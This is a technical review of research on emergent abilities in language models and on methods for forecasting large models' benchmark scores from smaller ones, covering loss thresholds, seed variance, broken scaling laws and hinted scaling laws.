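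They then looked inside the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, excluding embeddings. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust each parameter. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same parts of the network to predict them. Many groups made sense, including one of tokens that continued numerical sequences.

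If these groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. The exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the two agree within the margin of error. However, the derivation concerns loss above the floor, and 0.083 is close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues found using a law without a floor. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.35 does account for a floor, and it implies a slope of −1.35, which is also within the margin of error. The test therefore can't distinguish between exponents that differ by a factor of four.

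If the quantization model is right, it explains why only some benchmarks jump. Under that model, a score rises abruptly if the task depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same scale, and gradually if it depends on skills that models learn at different scales.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained their 1.5- and 6-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens and their 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion, all from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

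On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, its Chinese equivalent C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then rose gradually, without a jump. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed near chance on these four benchmarks.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. For a fixed amount of text, loss falls with model size, so a threshold $\eta$ in the loss implies one in the number of parameters:

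$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

$N_0$ and $\alpha$ come from the scaling law for loss, and $L_\infty$ is the floor that the loss approaches. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, a loss threshold half as far above the floor would require a model about seven times larger.

The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues switched to continuous metrics, which is evidence against scoring as the cause. They didn't do this for the two GSM8K benchmarks, so exact match could still explain the flat stretch there. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, rose from the beginning, which is evidence against the idea that the models had not yet learned to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks with a threshold are simply harder.

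The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer used in that study, and the existence of such a threshold has not been confirmed in other model families. In published results for Meta's LLaMA models and for Pythia, scores also follow loss. However, the largest Pythia model is still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the LLaMA results don't include the curves needed to check for a threshold.

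### Percolation in an artificial language

A threshold in the loss doesn't explain what the model has learned at that point. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter definition of emergence. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if performance on several tasks improves nonlinearly at the same time, and if this coincides with the model learning a structure in the data that the ability depends on.

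They tested the definition with an artificial language whose structure they knew. It had a grammar and rules about which of 18,000 properties could go with which of 900 entities, much as a telephone can ring but can't walk. The entities and properties were divided into ten classes. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

Physicists track a phase transition with an order parameter, a quantity that measures the new structure, such as magnetisation in a magnet. Lubana and colleagues used two order parameters, which measured whether the model's sentences followed the grammar and whether they respected the rules about entities and properties. They called the second measure type checks.

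| Training steps, roughly | What the model learned | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Grammar | It began to put more words in the right place when unscrambling |
| 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects go together | Unscrambling and building sentences improved suddenly soon afterwards |
| 10,000 | Which descriptions suit which entities | Both tasks began to improve on descriptive sentences, after a short delay |

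In the last phase, the model reached 30–35% on type checks for descriptions. Memorising pairs would have got it to only about 15%, or 20% at best, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

Lubana and colleagues explain this last transition with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join up. Each entity and property can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two that have appeared together in a training sentence. If "man" and "lawyer" share a property, and men walk, the model can infer that lawyers probably walk too. When there are few lines, the dots form only small clusters, so most such inferences are impossible. Once there are enough lines, a large cluster forms and connects many pairs indirectly.

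For $E$ entities and $K$ properties joined at random, the large cluster starts to form at about $\sqrt{EK}$ lines. One class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its large cluster would start to form at about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines. Training adds lines, so the theory predicts that the number of training steps before the transition is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, which means that four times as many properties should double the number of steps.

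The prediction held for type checks and for a continuous metric, the average probability the model assigned to valid properties. When Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by $\sqrt{K}$, the transitions for different values of $K$ lined up, much as curves for magnets of different sizes do in finite-size scaling.

The transition for unscrambling instead moved as $K^{1.5}$, so quadrupling the number of properties made it come eight times later. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The theory therefore predicted when the model would learn the structure, but not when it would improve at a task that depends on that structure, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. The experiment also varied the amount of training data, not the size of the model.

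### Jumps over training time

In grokking, another kind of sudden learning, a network fits its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then rapidly learns to solve them. This shows that learning can be abrupt, but it happens in a single network of fixed size. Lubana and colleagues add that explanations of grokking often involve a phase of memorising the training data. Such explanations are unlikely to apply when a model sees most examples only once, as language models usually do. In Du and colleagues' training text, 93.4% of documents appeared only once.

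A jump over training time also doesn't necessarily produce a jump across model sizes. Suppose a small model would acquire an ability at step 12,000 and a large one at step 8,000. If a researcher stops training both at step 10,000, the ability seems to require the larger model, but by step 15,000 both models would have it.

### When success depends on the random seed

Most scaling curves show only one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated training many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training data.

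| Task | Test | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 |
| Addition | Length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 | 200 |
| Turning statements into questions | Sentences that reveal which grammatical rule the model learned | 80 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, after partly resetting and retraining a language model | 80 |

(For the larger of the two models in the MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues give 80 seeds in one place and 20 in another.)

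At many model sizes, runs fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two seeds from the counting task, chosen as the most extreme of the 250. Accuracy for seed 93 jumped between two neighbouring sizes, while accuracy for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line, although both used the same data and settings. The same seed number gives unrelated initial weights at different sizes, so each point on a curve is effectively a new draw. The curve jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

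Suppose a training run has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of success at five increasing model sizes. The average over many runs rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, and a 41% chance of seeing the results go back and forth. Three runs per size would help, but at the middle size all three would still have the same result a quarter of the time.

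On this account, each run either learns the skill or doesn't, and scale smoothly changes the probability that it does. A forecast would then need both the chance of success at a given scale and the score of a successful run. For example, Delphi's 25.9% on GSM8K comes from the only model at its largest scale, so we can't tell from it what another seed would have scored.

These results don't rule out thresholds. In the counting task, one-layer networks never handled the longer sequences at any width, even though they were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

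The two clusters in addition remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so exact match didn't create them. Clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, where a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). The ordinary training loss had one peak. Runs with similar training loss can therefore differ in what they have learned, which complicates Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts scores.

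Larger models were not always more reliable. In the question task, three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. In the counting task, average accuracy fell as width increased over some range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

It is less clear how much this applies to large language models. Training many of them from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters scored either near 0% or at least 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so the low-scoring runs were mainly models that hadn't learned to answer in the right format. The runs with 1.5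 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. This is good evidence that seeds can affect whether a model learns a format, but weaker evidence that they determine whether a large model acquires knowledge or reasoning ability.

### Can scores reveal a new phase?

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects that outward scores cannot show that a network has entered a new phase. It argues that emergence, in the complexity-science sense, requires a reorganisation that makes a simpler description of the system possible. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses properties such as pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking each molecule. By this standard, a computer program that suddenly starts working when someone adds its last missing loop does not show emergence.

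They also point out that temperature is a single number an experimenter can change, whereas a larger training run changes a huge number of interdependent parameters, and more text brings in more of the world's structure. Training might have added the ability to the network piece by piece. To show otherwise, researchers would need to find something like a compressed internal representation, a new set of internal building blocks or a general method that works on other tasks, and connect it to the improved performance.

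Du and colleagues report only losses and scores, which don't meet this standard. Zhao and colleagues show that training runs end in distinct outcomes and that successful networks can handle longer problems than they trained on. This suggests that those networks learned a general method, but the inference rests on behaviour alone. Michaud and colleagues looked inside a network, but they grouped gradients only in their smallest model, so they couldn't see whether anything reorganised as models grew.

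Lubana and colleagues come closest to showing a real change in what a model has learned. Their model inferred pairs it had never seen, and its attention patterns came to reflect sentence structure as it learned the grammar. But their order parameters are still scores of the model's output. These scores are more informative than ordinary benchmarks because the researchers designed the language and knew which structure each score measured, an advantage nobody has with ordinary text.

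*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a 2023 study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, found that a language model's loss dropped at the same time as the model formed a new internal representation of syntax. Krakauer and colleagues therefore consider it a candidate for real emergence. They also discuss a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. That case involved no increase in scale, and later work suggested that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

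Their objection applies equally to people who deny that emergence has occurred. The account of emergence behind it doesn't require an abrupt change, so a score that rises smoothly can't rule out a reorganisation, just as a jump can't establish one. Someone who only needs to know when a model will pass a test can ignore the distinction between a change in score and a reorganisation. It matters more for judging whether the ability will carry over to unfamiliar problems, because that depends on how the model solves the ones it was tested on.

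## How well do small models' benchmark scores predict those of large ones?

Forecasters have tried several methods for predicting the benchmark scores of large models. Some predict the loss first and then convert it into a score. Others fit the score directly to compute, or pool results from many developers' models. They often report errors of only a few percentage points, but the gap in scale they cover varies widely, and two of the methods don't predict a larger model's score from smaller models.

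### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, so two models with the same loss on the correct answers can have very different scores. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that these differences don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which might make this possible, but in the study, the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability for the correct one.

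Predictability also depends on the format of the test. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared three ways of asking the MMLU exam questions. In the usual format, the model chooses a letter, and compute explained 28% of the variation in its loss on the answers. When the model had to continue the question with the text of an answer, compute explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. In the third format, the model sees the lettered options and has to produce both the letter and the text. Compute then explained 61% of the variation, and the best accuracy was 81.3%. Some of the unpredictability on MMLU therefore comes from the question format, which researchers can change with little loss of accuracy.

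### From compute to loss to score

Meta used two steps to forecast the benchmark accuracy of the largest model in its 2024 Llama 3 family, which has 405 billion parameters. It first trained small models and fitted a curve relating their training compute to their loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, including the older Llama 2 models to cover lower losses. Meta put the large model's compute into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second. The small models used at most $10^{22}$ FLOP, a few thousand times less than the large one. Meta reported that the forecast for the ARC Challenge benchmark was only slightly too low.

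The second curve usually has the form

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the most a model can gain above that, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ sets the steepness. At the midpoint, an error of $\delta$ in the predicted loss becomes an error of about $ak\delta/4$ in accuracy. If $a$ is 0.75 and $k$ is 8, for example, missing the loss by 0.02 nats shifts the forecast by three percentage points. The same mistake matters much less near the top or bottom of the curve.

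Held and colleagues used the same procedure on MMLU, with 255 models trained on $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP and one larger model with 8 billion parameters. Their curve also matched models from Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which they hadn't used in the fit. The relation between loss and accuracy therefore held across developers, which is good evidence for the second stage. These models don't test the first stage in the same way, because the curve from compute to loss came only from the team's own training runs.

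### Directly from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy without first predicting the loss, by fitting a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy. They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and fitted the formula to runs with 20 tokens per parameter. At up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, the average error was two percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, where the large models scored about 58%. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score.

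Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-stage method on the same runs. Its forecasts were off by 4.4 points with a straight line for the second stage and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve. The direct law's average error in this comparison was 1.5 points, slightly lower than the figure given earlier. They blame the two-stage method's larger errors on mistakes that build up over the two stages. That is plausible, but a test on other models, described below, gives some evidence that the second stage is unreliable even when the loss is known exactly. If so, the build-up of errors can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also comes from the team that proposed the direct law, so an independent one would be more convincing.

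OpenAI had used a very similar formula in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to forecast how often the model would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. It extrapolated from models trained with a thousand times less compute. The one difference is that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, whereas Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average accuracy. An average of logarithms can't be used if a small model never solves one of the problems, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

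The GPT-4 forecast extrapolated much further than the 6.7-fold test, but it covered only one benchmark and excluded the hardest problems. Neither result shows what happens on tasks that small models can't do at all. Krajewski and colleagues say that their law becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Below that amount, forecasters need other methods, such as giving the models partial help, as van Adrichem and colleagues did.

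The direct law also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows without bound. Some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions, so Krajewski and colleagues offer a version in which accuracy levels off below 100%. As with the floor of a loss curve, an accurate forecast for a model seven times larger is weak evidence about which limit is right.

### Pooling models from many developers

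Few people can afford to train 130 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. Compute alone is a poor way to compare these models, because some developers get much more capability from the same amount than others do. The study therefore looked for a common measure of capability in the models' scores on eight benchmarks.

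They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%. If $S$ stands for these three numbers, the method assumes

$$S = \theta_f\ln C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\beta\cdot S + \alpha)$$

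where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how well family $f$ turns compute into capability, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ belong to the task and are the same for all families.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B ($8.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP), then tested it on 30 models trained with more. They chose tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that amount because many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. The predictions followed the rise in scores well and had much smaller squared errors than predictions based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in advance and later checked them on 20 new models,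 including Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with several hundred times as much compute as the limit.

However, these predictions need the large model's scores on the other benchmarks, so someone has to train and test it first. The method shows that a model's scores on different tasks are closely related, but not that small models alone can predict them. It is still useful when a test is expensive to run. For example, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's results on ordinary benchmarks and weaker models' agent scores to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, they would also have to use the first equation, and its errors would carry over into the second.

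Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high a score developers can reach after post-training a model with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve near the top of the scores. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so only about 2% of models lie above the curve. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the fitted score is 83% for following instructions (IFEval) and 54% for hard mathematics problems (MATH Level 5).

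They tested whether a curve fitted to one period's models also held for models from the next, and reported an average calibration error of 2.2%, against 3.6% for a single ceiling that ignores compute. This error measures how far off the predicted share of models below the curve was, and does not directly measure how many points a score was off. Since only 2% of models should lie above the curve, an error of 2.2 percentage points could mean that about twice as many do. They also restricted the main test to amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it shows how well the curves hold over time, but not whether they extend to larger models.

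The curves changed little between periods on four of the six benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception. In a separate fit that uses model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. The early mathematics curve did not mark a lasting limit for small models, because developers found better ways to train models of the same size.

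### A network that predicts the rest of a training run

All the methods so far assume a particular shape for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to continue curves of any shape. Its training data came from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. To predict accuracy over the last 80% of a new run, the network uses the accuracies from the first 20%, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens of a validation text.

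Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the true future loss, so all of its error came from the second stage. The error was about four times higher on new model families than on repeats of familiar runs. This suggests that Krajewski and colleagues were right to distrust two-stage forecasts, but that better loss predictions wouldn't be enough to make them accurate.

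The network also worked for models with up to 12 billion parameters, twelve times larger than any it had learned from. But it needs data from the first fifth of the large model's own training run, so it extrapolates by at most a factor of five in compute, within a single run. It could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but not whether to start one.

The table puts the tests side by side. Their error figures measure different things and can't be ranked.

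| Method | Data for the fit | What it predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, as tested by Krajewski and colleagues | Own models, up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP | Models with up to 6.7 times more compute | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| Direct law, Krajewski and colleagues | The same models | The same larger models | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
| Pooled benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues | 47 public models, up to $8.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP | Stronger models, given their other scores | Varies by task, smaller than from compute |
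| Upper boundary, Zhang and colleagues | One period's public models | The next period's models, at similar compute | 2.2 points in the share below the curve |
| Learned predictor, Hu and colleagues | 144 runs, plus the first fifth of the new run | The rest of the new run | 2.0 points |

### How many tasks scale predictably?

These results look better than those in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks. Scores plotted against a simple transformation of the loss fell close to a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or rose suddenly.

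The text used to measure loss can also change the result, even when the models and their benchmark scores stay the same. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

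The average loss on one text seems to be too little information to predict benchmark scores. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors on 14 benchmarks with a formula that converts losses into accuracy, but fitting the formula accurately required losses on more than 200 validation sets.

Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and found that three showed different patterns for the two teams. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly with one team's models but changed direction with the other team's, which were tested on a version with fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range.

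The 39% figure counts how many tasks fit a straight line, not how many a forecaster could predict to within a few points. A task whose scores rise along a smooth S-shaped curve would count as a breakthrough. A four-option task on which every model guesses would count as having no trend, even though 25% might be an excellent forecast for the next model. Lourie and colleagues also say that they are judging current practice. They think better methods might make scores more predictable, just as neural networks became easier to train once researchers learned how to design and initialise them.

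Krajewski and colleagues present their direct law as such an improvement, and it answers part of the criticism. It needs no validation text, so choosing a different text cannot reverse its results. It also allows for S-shaped curves and passed a test on larger models, a more demanding check than a good fit.

The fit by Krajewski and colleagues mostly covers easier cases. It used twelve popular benchmarks and left out models that scored close to chance. The training data also included code and worked mathematics, which the coding and mathematics benchmarks require. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, those models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics, and only eight of the twelve benchmarks were far enough above chance for a fit. Lourie and colleagues describe this kind of dependence on the setup. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that scores on mixed tasks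 like those in BIG-Bench can still jump or change direction.

Forecasts of scores on harder reasoning tasks have had less testing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says that earlier scaling laws for scores had not covered tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Zhang and colleagues had partly covered the first of these. They fitted boundaries to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found them stable over time, but didn't test whether they hold at larger amounts of compute. For now, the evidence supports forecasts over less than one order of magnitude for familiar benchmarks, with a fixed training recipe and models already well above chance. Claims about new tasks or a thousandfold increase in compute need separate tests.

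### Curves that turn

A score can also fall as models grow and then recover. In 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. One winning task, hindsight neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Taking a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad decision, even if the person happens to win. In the prompt's worked examples, every outcome matched the odds, so the examples also fit the wrong rule that a decision is good if it turns out well. Larger models followed this wrong rule more often.

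A Google team led by Jason Wei later tested the prize's eleven winning tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then rose on six tasks (a pattern known as U-shaped scaling), kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also described a reversal on hindsight neglect, where accuracy had fallen across OpenAI's smaller models but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

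The Google team suggested that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. The smallest models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the easier task and score below chance, and the largest learn to ignore it. If this is right, the fall in the score is a sign of progress, because the model has learned the easier task, though not yet the intended one. But a forecaster can't tell from the fall how much larger a model must be for its score to recover.

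Researchers disagree about how often scores fall as models grow. Held and colleagues call this inverse scaling rare, while Lourie and colleagues consider irregular behaviour of this kind quite common. They may disagree because Held and colleagues discuss the general decline in error with scale, while Lourie and colleagues classify scores on individual tasks.

### Breaks beyond the measured range

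Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula, the broken neural scaling law, that can describe curves like these. With one break, it is

$$y = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $y$ can be a score or an error rate, $a$ is a constant offset and $d$ is the amount of compute at which the break occurs. Well below $d$, the last factor is almost 1, so the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent $c_0$. Well above $d$, the exponent becomes $c_0 + c_1$. If that sum has the opposite sign to $c_0$, the curve changes direction. A smaller $f$ makes the break sharper. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

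However, $c_1$ has almost no effect on the curve until compute gets close to $d$. Suppose the largest measured model has an error rate of 40% on a hypothetical benchmark. Let $C$ be compute as a multiple of that model's, and let $a = 0$, $b = 0.4$, $c_0 = 0.1$ and $f = 0.25$, with a break at $d = 100$.

| Compute (largest measured model = 1) | No break | Faster progress, $c_1 = 0.2$ | Reversal, $c_1 = -0.2$ |
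|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 12.6% | 31.8% |
| 10,000 | 15.9% | 6.3% | 40.0% |

Even a model ten times larger than any in the data would fit all three curves. For a model ten thousand times larger than any in the data, one curve predicts an error rate of 6%, while another predicts that the error rate will have risen back to that of the largest measured model.

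A more gradual break affects the curve earlier, but only very slightly. With $f = 1$, the three curves already differ by 0.08 percentage points at the largest measured model. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone shifts an error rate of 40% by about 1.5 points, and detecting the difference reliably would take around 1.5 million questions. Even then, if a forecaster had to estimate $b$ and $c_0$ from the same data, slightly different values for these parameters could account for much of the difference.

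The extra constants can also make forecasts worse when there is no break to find. In tests by Krajewski and colleagues, the formula with one break fit the small models' scores more closely than the direct law did, but its forecasts for larger models were less accurate on average. Its forecasts were more accurate on some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so a break may sometimes be worth including once the data show one. To forecast a break that no measured model has reached, a researcher needs evidence beyond the fitted scores, such as a theory of how models learn the task or another measurement that changes before the score does.

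## Can an ability be forecast while small models still score zero?

Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score only if it has started to change as models grow. If every small model gets every question wrong, the results are equally consistent with models mastering the task with ten times more compute and with models never mastering it.

In a hypothetical example, two accuracy curves are both sigmoids in the logarithm of compute. The steep one reaches 50% at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the shallow one at about $3\times10^{24}$. At $10^{21}$ FLOP both give 0.09%, so a model would usually answer none of 256 test questions correctly. But at $10^{23}$ FLOP the steep curve gives 99.9% and the shallow one 4.7%.

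Fits to real data go wrong in the same way. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

Predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, doesn't solve the problem by itself. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the second stage only to small Delphi models, they got a nearly flat line at zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points. The Marin team's own GSM8K forecast, described in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, also used observational scaling laws, which relied on other developers' models that already scored above zero. A developer training the world's strongest model has no such models to use.

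### Three kinds of hint

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, the paper by van Adrichem and colleagues, takes another route. It makes the benchmark easier until small models score above zero, then uses the easier versions to work out what a large model would score on the original. The amount of help is the hint level $H$, and $H = 0$ is the original benchmark. There are three ways to give the help:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution. At $H = 0.3$ it sees the first 30%.
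- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At $H = 0.3$ it leaves 30% of the words visible.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, so a large $H$ leaves the teacher in control.

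The teacher for Delphi was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers put the reference solution into the teacher's context as if it were its own earlier answer, and asked it for another way to solve the problem.

This kind of help raises small models' scores well above zero. When shown half the words of the solution, every Delphi model of at least $9\times10^{18}$ FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas models below $10^{22}$ FLOP scored at most 2% without help.

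### One curve for scale and help

Van Adrichem and colleagues then fit a single formula to all the models at all hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\Big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma\big(\beta_1\log_{10}C + \beta_2H + \beta_3\big)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the standard sigmoid, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ is the sigmoid's lower end, and $F$ is a flat floor. For model families without published compute figures across their sizes, parameter count replaces $C$. The important assumption is that one unit of help $H$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$, for every model.

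An invented case shows how this produces a forecast. Let $A = 1$, $B = F = 0$, $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 6$ and $\beta_3 = -47$.

| Compute (FLOP) | No hint | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.1% | 1.8% | 26.9% |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.7% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| $10^{23}$ (not yet trained) | 26.9% | | |

In the right-hand column, the quantity inside the sigmoid rises by 2 for each factor of ten in compute, from −3 to −1 to 1. In the row for $10^{21}$ FLOP, each half unit of help adds 3, so removing the full unit lowers that model's value from 1 to −5. Two more factors of ten in compute add 4, which gives −1, or 26.9%, for the bottom row. The "no hint" column alone provides little basis for this prediction.

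The forecast therefore extrapolates twice, up in scale and down in help, and the second extrapolation is easy to overlook. Nobody can directly measure what the first bit of help is worth to a small model, because the model scores near zero either way. If the step from no hint to $H = 0.5$ were worth 2 instead of 3, the large model would score 50%, and the small models' scores would have given the forecaster almost no warning. This worry has some basis in the data, since showing a model part of the solution changed its score very little until it had seen most of it.

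### How the forecasts did

Logit mixing forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score to within three points of the actual 25.9%, using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine different cut-offs for the largest model in the fit. The average error was 3.3 points and the worst was 6.6, from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

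The ordinary curve, fitted to unhinted scores from only the three smallest models (up to about $1.8\times10^{19}$ FLOP), overpredicted the larger models' scores. Fitted to models up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, it underpredicted them by 13 points, and adding models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP only reduced that error to 12 points. The curve was probably following noise, since adding a few near-zero scores changed the sign of its error.

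Noise also affects hinting. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one random seed per compute budget instead of averaging up to three, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Chance may matter most at small sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that some seeds of the smaller models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten seeds learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters.

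Truncation and masking don't require a teacher, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also test them on released model families. The average of the two forecasts was more accurate than the ordinary curve for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 case above, the average was off by 3 points, compared with 88 for the ordinary curve. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

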